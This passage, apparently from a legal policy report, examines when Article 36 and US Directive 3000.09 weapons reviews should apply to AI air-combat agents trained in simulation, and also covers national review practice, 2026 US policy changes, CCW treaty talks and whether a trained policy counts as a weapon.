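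Buchan's definition leaves a gap for privately funded development. A company could train an air-combat agent for years before any government looked at it, and until then no state would be studying it. Buchan partly fills this gap with a separate duty under the Geneva Conventions, to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law, which in his view obliges states to stop private actors on their territory from developing weapons that cannot comply with that law. But a government can hardly stop work it does not know about, and simulated development is easy to overlook because it needs no test range or explosives.

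### Reasons to start early

The simplest argument for this view is that Article 36 includes the word "study". If the drafters had written only "acquisition or adoption", the article would still have kept unlawful weapons out of service. Lawyers normally try to read a treaty so that every word has some effect, and "study" has none if a state can skip review during research.

Lawand also argues for early review on grounds of cost. Procurement can take years, and a state that leaves its review until the end may already have paid for a weapon it cannot lawfully use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) gives much the same reason for keeping military lawyers in constant contact with procurement teams.

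The cost argument is weaker for trained policies than for missiles. A late change to a missile can mean new tooling as well as new tests. A team changes an agent's reward function by editing a formula and retraining, which takes hours or weeks. Retraining stays fairly cheap throughout a programme, but work that depends on one particular version, such as flight tests and safety evidence, is expensive. Early legal advice can still save money, mainly by sparing the team a second round of testing.

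For AI, a stronger argument for early review is that reviewers need to know how a system learned its behaviour. Buchan writes that they must be able to understand the training as well as the test results and any computer modelling. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does. Tests may show that a weapon reliably distinguishes combatants from civilians, but if nobody can explain why, Buchan warns, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". He adds that systems trained on incomplete or synthetic data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. This warning applies to agents trained entirely in a simulator, because all their training data is synthetic.

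A lawyer who follows the work from the start can ask why the team weighted one reward above another while the people who chose the weights still remember. If a reviewer arrives late and cannot get an explanation, only broad remedies remain. Buchan mentions restricting the system to defence, or to stable and predictable environments, and requiring direct human control at all times. If none of these is possible or adequate, the reviewer may have to keep the weapon off the battlefield.

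But good records could give a later reviewer much of the same knowledge. The need to understand training is a stronger reason to give lawyers access to the early work than to have them present while it happens.

### Objections to reviewing research

Article 36 requires a state to assess a weapon's employment. Lawand, following the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, accepts that this means normal or expected use, and that a state does not have to foresee every misuse. She also writes that reviewers cannot assess a weapon apart from how forces will use it. At the study stage there may be no expected use, in which case a reviewer would have to invent one and the legal opinion would concern a hypothetical weapon.

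McClelland's concern is more practical. He wants formal written legal advice to coincide with the main decisions in a programme, because otherwise the people making those decisions may not consider it properly. He still thinks it clearly useful for developers to get a legal opinion early, even while they are working out the concept. In his account, acquisition begins when the armed forces identify something they want to do but cannot with their current equipment. A research project may be years from that point, with no decision for the lawyer to inform.

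One can also argue that research is not yet a new weapon. The duty of review covers the study of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and a team testing whether reinforcement learning can cope with air combat at all may only be studying a technique. Requiring legal review of every technique with a possible military use would bring in a good deal of computer science. Lawand advises anyone unsure whether something is a weapon to ask the reviewing authority. This is sensible, but it only helps if the researchers realise that there is a doubt.

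### An air-combat agent with no aircraft

Suppose a state party's defence ministry pays a company to train an agent like Lockheed's contest entry. The company uses a computer model of a generic fighter with a gun, and no air force has chosen an aircraft for the agent.

Under Buchan's definition, the company is carrying out a study on the state's behalf. The objection that this is only research looks weak here, because the ministry has paid for a program that shoots down aircraft, not for a general-purpose learning algorithm. It would have been much stronger if applied to the academics who first developed the algorithm. Lawyers can still dispute whether such a program already counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare before anyone installs it.

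The lack of a defined use is a more serious problem. Lawand's guide starts with bans on specific weapons, then moves to the general rules that apply to all weapons. The table applies some of the main questions to the ministry's agent.

| Question | What a reviewer could say now |
|---|---|
| Does a specific ban cover this kind of weapon? | No treaty bans air-combat agents as such |
| Would it cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering? | That depends mostly on the ammunition, and nobody has chosen any |
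| Can its users direct it at a specific military objective? | That depends on the aircraft's sensors and on how people assign targets |
| Would it make civilians harder to protect? | Nobody knows yet, but the reviewer can check whether training ever included civil aircraft |
| Would it attack aircrew who have parachuted from a damaged aircraft? | Nobody knows, and a simulator that ends each fight at the kill cannot show it |

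Only the first question has a firm answer, so the state cannot complete its determination. Most of the other answers depend on decisions nobody has made. The last two rows are still useful. If the company's simulator contains only two fighters, as Lockheed's contest did, a lawyer could point out that the agent has never had to tell a fighter from an airliner. The team could then add airliners before training the next version, without needing to know which aircraft will eventually carry the agent.

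Buchan's position allows for this kind of partial answer, because he holds that the duty to review starts when a weapon is studied but that a review at the exploratory stage need not be particularly intensive. The lack of a defined use is a good argument against a full early review, but he does not ask for one.

His position has a different weakness. He does not say how little review would be enough, so a ministry could claim that a single telephone call was a light review. British practice suggests a workable minimum. When the UK's reviewing lawyers conclude that a piece of equipment does not need review, they write a "non-review", which records the decision for the procurement team and for government records. For an agent with no aircraft, a lawyer could write a page or two on what the agent is for, which questions nobody can answer yet and what should prompt a fuller review.

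Such a note would have to cover the reward function, the training opponents and the simulator rather than one version of the agent, because in a series as long as Lockheed's, a legal opinion on any single version would soon have been out of date.

### When states begin their reviews

National practice is uneven, even among states with long experience of reviews.

| State | When review starts | Rule specific to AI or autonomy |
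|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | When the ministry commits funds to developing a specific capability | None in the 2016 account |
| Norway | As early as possible, usually in the concept or study phase | None in the 2017 account |
| Sweden | When an agency asks, although the reviewing body encourages early requests | None in the 2017 account |
| Netherlands | When one of the armed services asks to procure or introduce a weapon | None in the 2017 account |
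| Australia | For autonomous weapon systems, from inception | Review is to cover the system's whole lifecycle |

The British procedure has three fixed points: "Initial Gate", the funding decision in the table; "Main Gate", when the UK Ministry of Defence commits fully to buying a particular piece of equipment; and entry into service. Between these points, the ministry expects procurement teams to give its lawyers all relevant documents as soon as they are available, including the results of computer modelling. Reviews also cover software that processes target data. This would give a lawyer good access to simulated development once a programme exists. Research before Initial Gate gets no formal review, and a research project may have no procurement team for the lawyers to talk to.

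Norway comes closer to the text of Article 36. Its reviews normally take place in the concept or study phase, but Boulanin and Verbruggen describe this as the point when the military has identified its needs and defined its objectives. An agent with no assigned aircraft might not have reached that point. Two other Norwegian rules could apply to simulated work sooner. The defence research institute must tell the ministry, without being asked, about any international research programme it joins that might have legal implications. Norway also assesses systems that support operational planning, a category that seems to include tools like the US Army's AGAMOTTO.

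Sweden requires its armed forces, defence research agency and other agencies to report all weapon projects to an independent delegation. In 2017 the delegation was completing two or three reviews a year. It can advise an agency to redesign a weapon or limit its use, but its decisions are not legally binding. Early requests for review matter more for software than for a new airframe. If Saab's agents reach service within months, late notice of such a project will leave the delegation very little time to examine it.

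The Dutch procedure starts the latest of the five, when a service wants a new weapon or type of ammunition. A Dutch research laboratory could therefore train an air-combat agent for years without a formal review. Dutch reviewers have nonetheless approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without attaching conditions.

Australia has gone furthest on autonomous weapons. Its 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, states that legal review of autonomous weapon systems will extend across the lifecycle of a system "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan agrees with the guide about when review should begin. But he does not think that Article 36 requires continuous review, and would repeat a review only when the system changes materially. The guide's rule applies to autonomous weapon systems, so it could still miss an agent that officials regard as a research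 tool.

How parties apply a treaty can be evidence of what it means. Norwegian and Australian practice supports the view that the duty to review begins when a weapon is studied, while Dutch practice fits better with the view that a single review before use is enough. Practice does not settle the question because so few procedures have been published.

Researchers know of fewer than 20 states that have a formal review procedure. SIPRI gave that figure when it published Boulanin's report on reviews of autonomous weapons. Buchan still uses it in 2026, but he takes it from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, so the number may have changed. The figure may also be an undercount, because governments often keep reviews secret and Article 36 does not oblige them to set up a permanent body. Even so, more than 170 states are parties to the treaty, and for most of them, whether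 anyone reviews new weapons at all is a much more pressing question than the exact meaning of "study".

### The United States

The United States and Sweden both set up formal legal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The United States has not ratified the Protocol and treats these reviews as a matter of its own rules. According to Buchan, it has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Costa Rica took the opposite view in a 2023 statement collected in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*.

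Buchan doubts that Article 36 is customary law, partly because so few parties seem to comply with it. He thinks the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which binds the United States, does require a review before a new weapon reaches the battlefield. But he describes that duty as narrower than Article 36, which also covers weapons that a state is still studying or developing. On his account, international law therefore doesn't require the United States to review a weapon while researchers are still studying it.

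The legal review clause in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 mentions "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" but not study, and the department's general acquisition rules have used similar wording. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the general rules did not specify when lawyers should review a weapon or who should request the review. The rules required only that the weapon meet the legal requirements before a service acquired it. Developers and testers could consult lawyers informally before then.

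Individual services can set stricter rules. A 1994 Air Force instruction, which Lawand quotes, called for review at the earliest possible stage of acquisition, "including the research and development stage". That timing is close to Article 36's. But the Air Force's 2011 version, as Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it, did not count aircraft or devices for training as weapons. An agent that served only as a practice opponent would probably have fallen outside that version, however early review was supposed to start.

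The American review is also narrower in scope. Lawyers generally ask whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited class. They usually leave questions about particular targets to those who plan and carry out the operation. This works well for a bomb because the crew chooses the target, but much of the legal risk of an air-combat agent lies in how it chooses and pursues targets. If the agent flies an aircraft with an ordinary gun, a lawyer could answer all three questions without learning much about how the agent was trained.

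Buchan expects more of an Article 36 review. Even where a commander must make the final judgement, he wants reviewers to consider whether a new weapon makes it harder to protect civilians, and to attach conditions if it does. He imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle performs well. In the American system, such questions fall more naturally to testers and to the senior officials who apply Directive 3000.09, and those officials do not review research.

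## Proposals for faster approval, for a statute and for a treaty

Directive 3000.09 is overdue for a rewrite, and the Trump administration wants AI to reach US forces faster. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning the directive's review process into a statute, which the Pentagon could not change by itself. Many governments want binding international limits on autonomous weapons, but whether a treaty is needed is still disputed. These proposals were mostly designed for finished weapons, so it takes some inference to tell what each would mean for an agent still in the simulator.

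### The push for speed

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 5 June President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that.

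The administration's main argument is competition. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while rivals deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not name the directive's senior reviews among them. He also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

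Critics have focused on the memorandum's change of priorities. EPIC, a privacy group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". For weapons, the journal's description seems more accurate, because the memorandum does not itself abolish any weapons review. Whether a safeguard disappears depends on how the Pentagon rewrites the directive.

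Another argument for faster approval is that rules go out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new rules on this technology could be obsolete within six months, and that the United States has to respond to whatever its adversaries bring into battle. This argument is stronger for trained policies than for most weapons. If enemy pilots found a manoeuvre that reliably beat an agent like Lockheed's, a team whose training runs take a few hours might have an answer the next day, but a three-month approval would leave every aircraft with the old version for those three months. It would also delay fixes for safety faults.

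It is much less clear that senior review causes such delays. No weapon had needed a senior review by 2019, and retraining would usually require a new one only if it took the weapon outside its approval. Horowitz, whose office produced that text, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. Anyone who wants to loosen the reviews should be able to name a weapon they delayed, but the Pentagon's secrecy makes that difficult for supporters as well as critics.

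Faster approval would not directly affect development in simulation, because research needs no senior approval. It would shorten the time between the simulator and the battlefield, leaving less time for anyone to notice a fault. But some less prominent parts of NSPM-11 might affect early work. Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to send the White House standard methods for testing AI, and he wants a test range for national security AI if Congress pays for it. He also tells agencies to prioritise research on steerability, which he defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". In reinforcement learning, that is roughly the purpose of a reward function. If the Pentagon applied the new testing methods to research projects, it could test an agent with them long before Milestone B.

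### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth also wants to reorganise how the military buys and uses autonomous weapons. In July he created a post, reporting directly to the top of the department, to manage uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct US forces across the services. In November he issued guidance to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

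The new command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. The officials in charge intend to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. They want "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the Army or Navy, and authority to acquire equipment. They write that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

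A command with those powers could commission an agent, send it on operations and have it retrained on what happened there. This could improve simulated development, since the people who fly with the agent would be well placed to tell its developers what the simulator leaves out. However, the same headquarters would want the weapon, pay for it and decide when it was ready. Under the 2023 text, the command would still need senior approval before fielding an autonomous weapon. But it could more easily miss the approval required before formal development if it improved its agents continuously and never held a conventional design review.

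### Senator Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. Gallego (2026) was concerned about any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces.

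Gallego warns that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians, and that the host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. He asks whether the Pentagon has assessed this danger. His argument is a good reply to the claim that military competition requires speed, because the United States could lose military power by fielding a bad weapon early as well as by fielding a good one late. An agent trained in a simulator may be particularly exposed to this kind of manipulation if an enemy can create situations that the agent's training never included.

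Only his last question mentions development. He asks whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, has staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during the "development, testing, and fielding" of these weapons. Someone in that job could ask a developer why a simulator contains no civilians, while it is still easy to add them.

Gallego had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. A defence official told the outlet that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". This statement does not address compressed testing, and it is hard to reconcile with a directive that sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no further operator intervention.

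### Putting the review process into law

Five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the 2023 directive's review process into law. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

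The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if something fails. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces a deep budget cut, would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". The committee also wants a database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and a ban on using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

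The main attraction of a statute is that it would be harder to change than the directive. Trump ordered a new version of the directive in one paragraph, with a 90-day deadline, whereas a change to the act would need a vote in Congress. Congress took a small step in this direction in the previous year's act, when it made the notification of waivers apply to any successor to the directive. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the coming revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that "Congress could make a difference" with a law on the central place of humans in decisions to use force.

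Congress could update the rules through the defence authorisation act it passes every year, which is also how often Trump wants the Pentagon to review the directive. Rounds's remark about rules going out of date would be a more serious objection to a law that Congress rarely revisits. Vagueness seems a bigger problem. NOTUS reported that the bill falls short of explaining what human judgement would look like, whereas the Arms Control Association regards the list of controls as an attempt to do so. The list would specify which controls engineers must build, but not when commanders should use them.

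Codification could even make things worse for simulated development. If Congress codifies the 2023 process unchanged, the first senior review will still be due at formal development and will still not cover research. The Pentagon could also require earlier reviews, but a manager who preferred to wait could then cite the stage Congress chose. The draft does require the Pentagon to design systems so that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate responsibility for the use of force. However, the directive already contains a similar duty, and neither text makes clear when design begins for a trained policy.

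The incident database could also cover earlier failures in simulation, depending on what counts as an incident. The fights that Lockheed's agent lost because of a different graphics processor would certainly count as unintended behaviour. But agents fail constantly during reinforcement learning, and a database of every simulated failure would be useless. Congress could limit the reporting duty to failures in versions that a team has picked for flight tests, which would cover the processor problem but leave out routine training failures.

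In mid-June the bill had not reached the Senate floor. The two houses of Congress can change or drop the committee's provisions, and they must agree on a single text before the president can sign it. The committee also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems, similar in purpose to Hegseth's. At the end of November the officials planning Hegseth's command were still preparing in case Congress did not give it the powers they wanted, so at least that part of the legislation remained unsettled.

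### The treaty talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

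Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working out an international instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to doing so.

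Accounts differ slightly on who stopped them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia. Jurist attributes the result to several military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

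Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere. The chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, raised this possibility in a March interview with Reuters, reported by Le Poidevin. Campaigners got a ban on anti-personnel landmines that way in the 1990s. A separate treaty would avoid the CCW's consensus rule, but the United States and Russia, which are both developing the weapons in question, would almost certainly stay out. It could also lose members, as the landmine ban has. Several European states have recently withdrawn from that ban over threats from Russia.

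### The case for agreed limits

At CCW meetings in 2015, several governments argued that states do not need a treaty if each reviews its own weapons properly. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, replied in an April 2016 briefing that national reviews cannot replace agreed limits.

Its first objection is that states would be judging themselves. The government considering an autonomous weapon would be its only reviewer, and would not have to publish the result or even disclose the review. No international body checks compliance. The group also objects that international law has no clear rule on how much human control a weapon needs, so two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. A permissive decision might then become a precedent for the next weapon.

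The group also argues in its briefing that reviews examine one weapon at a time, while the underlying worry is a general loss of human control over force. Reviewers are usually small teams of lawyers, and the group doubts that they should be making decisions about the future of warfare. It also objects that relying on reviews lets development continue until a state chooses to begin one. This objection applies well to development in simulation, because the defence ministry could have a working product and a reason to want approval by the time a lawyer saw the agent.

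The argument about standards is the most persuasive. A lawyer who reviews an air-combat agent while it is still in the simulator may understand exactly how it picks targets and still have no rule for deciding whether it has too much freedom to do so. An international limit would provide that rule, and would be most useful early on, when the team can still change the design easily.

The group Article 36 has weaker evidence that reviews fail. It notes a lack of evidence that national reviews have stopped states from adopting problematic weapons, but governments keep most reviews secret, so successes would also be hard to see. Dutch reviewers, for example, attach conditions to nearly everything they approve. Each country would also need someone to apply a treaty to new weapons. The group accepts that better national reviews would be welcome, and objects mainly to treating them as a substitute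 for a treaty.

### Development in the draft text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, regulates development less strictly than use. The right-hand column of the table shows how the draft's provisions would apply to an agent that has only run in a simulator.

| Activity | What the December 2025 draft provides | Effect on the simulated agent |
|---|---|---|
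| Use | A ban on using systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires | None until somebody uses it in a weapon |
| Manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" from these if a system cannot be used lawfully | Doubtful, because saving a network may not count as manufacture |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and other measures into account | Possibly some, but no outright ban |
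| Study | States should carry out legal reviews | An early review, if the agent counts as an autonomous weapon |

The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. An agent in a simulator is not combined with a real weapon, so a government could plausibly claim that none of the provisions in the table applies to the agent yet.

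The draft would also require states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This requirement concerns learning during operations, so a team could still train an agent through millions of simulated fights, fix its parameters and install it.

The text became somewhat stricter during 2026. Before the March session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The July draft contained requirements of this kind, as well as testing in realistic and variable environments. The previous December, the experts had listed legal reviews among the things states "should" do. On the last day of the September session, Türkiye's delegate included the paragraph on reviews among those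 worded as "must", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate added that such wording only reflected duties a state already had, and that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

In the same session, the chair recorded that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its capability, not on its intended purpose or primary function. That would make it harder for a government to exempt an armed system by calling it a training aid. This criterion does not settle what a network is capable of before anyone connects it to an aircraft.

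The clearest proposal to ban development is in the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which asked states to make it unlawful "to develop and use" autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross (ICRC) fears that such weapons, once developed, would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, which is a good reason to stop them before anyone finishes building one. The ban would probably not cover the air-combat agents described so far, since they target aircraft. The ICRC would still allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and a fighter jet would presumably qualify.

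### Checking a ban on simulated work

Even if states agreed to ban the development of certain agents, including in simulation, inspectors would have trouble finding the work. A missile programme needs test ranges, fuel and factories, but Lockheed trained its specialist agents on a rented machine, and the US Army's AGAMOTTO prototype needs only a gaming computer. The JSBSim flight software is free. Limits on large computing centres would not catch programmes this small.

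Even if inspectors found the right computer, they would have to work out what the agent was for, and a practice opponent can come from much the same methods and software as an agent meant for an aircraft, as Johns Hopkins APL's practice opponent did. The December draft would make inspection harder still, because it lets states keep the "minimum quantity necessary" of unlawful systems to train with or to develop countermeasures, and then requires them to destroy those systems. A limit on quantity makes sense for mines or missiles, but a trained policy is a file that anyone with access can copy in seconds, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

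Inspectors would learn most from the source code, the reward function and the training data. Governments and companies guard these closely, and Türkiye has stated on the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, or limit legitimate research and development. States could agree to more modest checks, such as showing inspectors, once a weapon entered service, how they had trained it. Those checks would come too late to stop the weapon's development and would still involve some of the secrets Türkiye wants to protect.

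A ban that nobody can verify may still be worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing biological weapons but has no system of routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret programme. But the convention gave other governments a clear rule to write into their own laws, and no state now openly claims a right to such weapons. A ban on developing autonomous weapons that target people could work the same way. Each government would have to police its own laboratories, probably relying heavily on the national legal reviews that the campaign group Article 36 considers insufficient.

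## Whether a trained policy is a weapon before it is installed in one

A trained policy that has only run in a simulator is a file of numbers. Directive 3000.09 and Article 36 are about weapons, so a research manager asked for an early review can plausibly reply that there is no weapon to review yet.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether that reply works, partly because they use different tests, which can give different results for the same software. They may ask whether it causes physical harm, what its owners intend to do with it, whether engineers have built it into a weapon, or whether it contributes to a decision to use force.

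In the common case where a defence ministry is training a network for a particular armed aircraft, it hardly matters whether the network is itself a weapon. Both sets of rules cover the development of a weapon as well as the finished product, so they cover the network as part of that development, as they would a half-finished fuse. Trained policies with no declared use, or a harmless one, are harder to classify.

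### Harm, intention and installation

International humanitarian law does not define "weapon". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and Buchan builds on this by treating any instrument that people can use to carry out attacks as a weapon. Violence here means killing or injuring people, or capturing, destroying or neutralising objects. An instrument therefore qualifies if it does physical harm in its normal or expected use, but an air-combat network stored on a server does no physical harm.

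A trained policy could be a weapon even though it is software. Some states, including France and Germany, treat certain cyber operations as attacks even when they damage only data or the working of a network, so in their view malware can be a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, a post from December 2025, suggests that legal criteria developed for cyber weapons can help determine which AI tools deserve scrutiny. The comparison is useful but limited, because malware can do damage using only the victim's own computer, whereas an air-combat network can do none until someone installs it in an armed aircraft.

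A test based on intention would apply earlier. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, defined weapons as devices and other items with "an intended effect of injuring, destroying, or disabling" enemy personnel or property. Under that definition, a network trained for an armed jet could reasonably be called a weapon, or part of one, but an identical network trained for a wargame could not.

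But intentions can change while the software stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius, a family of drones from the US company Anduril. An Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it attacks. It therefore operates semi-autonomously although it could operate autonomously, and a commander might reverse that choice more easily than an engineer could redesign the drone.

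The third test is whether a component is an integral element of a weapon. Many states review weapon systems as well as weapons, and the Netherlands and Switzerland argued in a 2017 paper that a component that meets this test belongs to the system. Their example was a targeting sensor that a state buys and installs as part of a missile. Buchan applies the same reasoning to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, decides whether to intercept them and adjusts the interceptor in flight. He regards all of it as one weapon system because it goes from identifying a target to engaging it without interruption. A trained policy that picked out an enemy aircraft and fired at it would easily pass this test once installed, but not before, because until then it is not an integral element of any weapon.

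This matters most in the United States, where lawyers review only weapons and weapon systems. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the equipment, personnel, services and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. That is broad enough to include a network that steers a missile, but only as part of a system that has a missile. A 1979 Army regulation, since replaced, used a much narrower definition that included only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, it excluded even a network installed in a gun, because the gun does the damage.

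### Means, methods and software that gives advice

Article 36 also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare. Most lawyers now distinguish means from weapons, though they once tended to treat the two words as synonyms. Buchan adopts McClelland's definition, under which a means is equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that uses it. A method is a general way of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of drones. The tactics a unit chooses for a particular operation do not count as a method.

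Software that only gives advice can be a means of warfare under this definition. Relying largely on press and human rights reports, Buchan considers three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures to attack. Human analysts check the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and officers make the final decisions. Buchan still concludes that all three are means of warfare because they help people identify targets. He excludes systems that only map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate.

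Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, makes the broader case for reviewing such systems in *Shifting the narrative* (2022), a post on a blog run by the ICRC. She argues that a state's choice of technologies can affect its offensive capability as much as its choice of weapons. She also objects to calling Article 36 a "weapons review", which makes it sound as if everything else were exempt. The article's wording supports her, since it would not need to mention means and methods if it covered only weapons.

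According to Buchan, Klonowska implied in an earlier article that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but concluded that what matters is that they are at least methods. The argument that they are methods is harder to apply to a single tool. An army that routinely let software rank its targets might well have adopted a new method of warfare, while one lieutenant who consults a planning program has probably only chosen a tactic.

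If such a system does need review, lawyers will also have more to examine. Vestner and Rossi find in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviews of AI systems used in relation to targeting must cover targeting law, including rules that reviewers have often left to commanders. A reviewer of a tool like AGAMOTTO, the Army's planning prototype, would want to know why its rewards did not account for harm to civilians.

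An American equivalent of Lavender might get no weapons review unless lawyers judged it an integral part of a weapon system. Military lawyers might still advise on the attacks that followed, but they would examine a list of targets rather than the software that produced it.

### Definitions that start from the software

Two proposals start with the algorithm to avoid the question of what a weapon is. *War-Algorithm Accountability* (Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh, 2016), a Harvard Law School briefing, introduced the term "war algorithm". A war algorithm must exist as computer code, take effect through a "constructed system", and be capable of operating in connection with armed conflict.

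Lewis explained the second and third conditions in Inverse's *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*. The constructed system is a manufactured platform that can gather information and help make a choice that comes at least partly from the algorithm. The algorithm doesn't have to be designed for war, as long as it can operate in one. A sparring agent could therefore become a war algorithm even if its designers' intentions never changed.

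The file alone would not qualify, because it has no platform. It would be a strained reading to say that an agent fighting inside a simulator already meets the second condition. The simulator runs on a manufactured computer, but the information the agent gathers is invented and its choices affect only other simulated aircraft. The same network would fit the definition much better on a planner's laptop, working from real intelligence reports.

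The second proposal, from CSIS, is that the Pentagon treat the whole software chain from sensing to strike as a weapon system in its pending revision of Directive 3000.09. CSIS's main example is Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map built by volunteers. Delta now combines drone feeds, satellite data and civilian reports, and Ukraine uses it to coordinate around 400 types of drones. CSIS expects software of this kind to eventually decide for itself what to strike and with which weapon. A definition limited to the drone would then exclude the software that made the decision.

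The directive's definition of autonomy opens with the words "A weapon system that", so software has to belong to a weapon system before its function matters. CSIS is therefore only half right when it argues that the directive already defines autonomy by what a system can do rather than what it is made of. CSIS proposes replacing the opening words with "any agent", whether the agent is installed in a munition or commands one from elsewhere, which would change the directive rather than clarify it.

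Just Security's article recommends only that the Pentagon keep its categories and explain how they apply to new cases, including "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for systems that plan and carry out multistep tasks. Some of these systems would propose courses of action to commanders, and according to the article, it is unclear where they fall under the directive. The article also warns that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any one weapon.

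### Ordinary software

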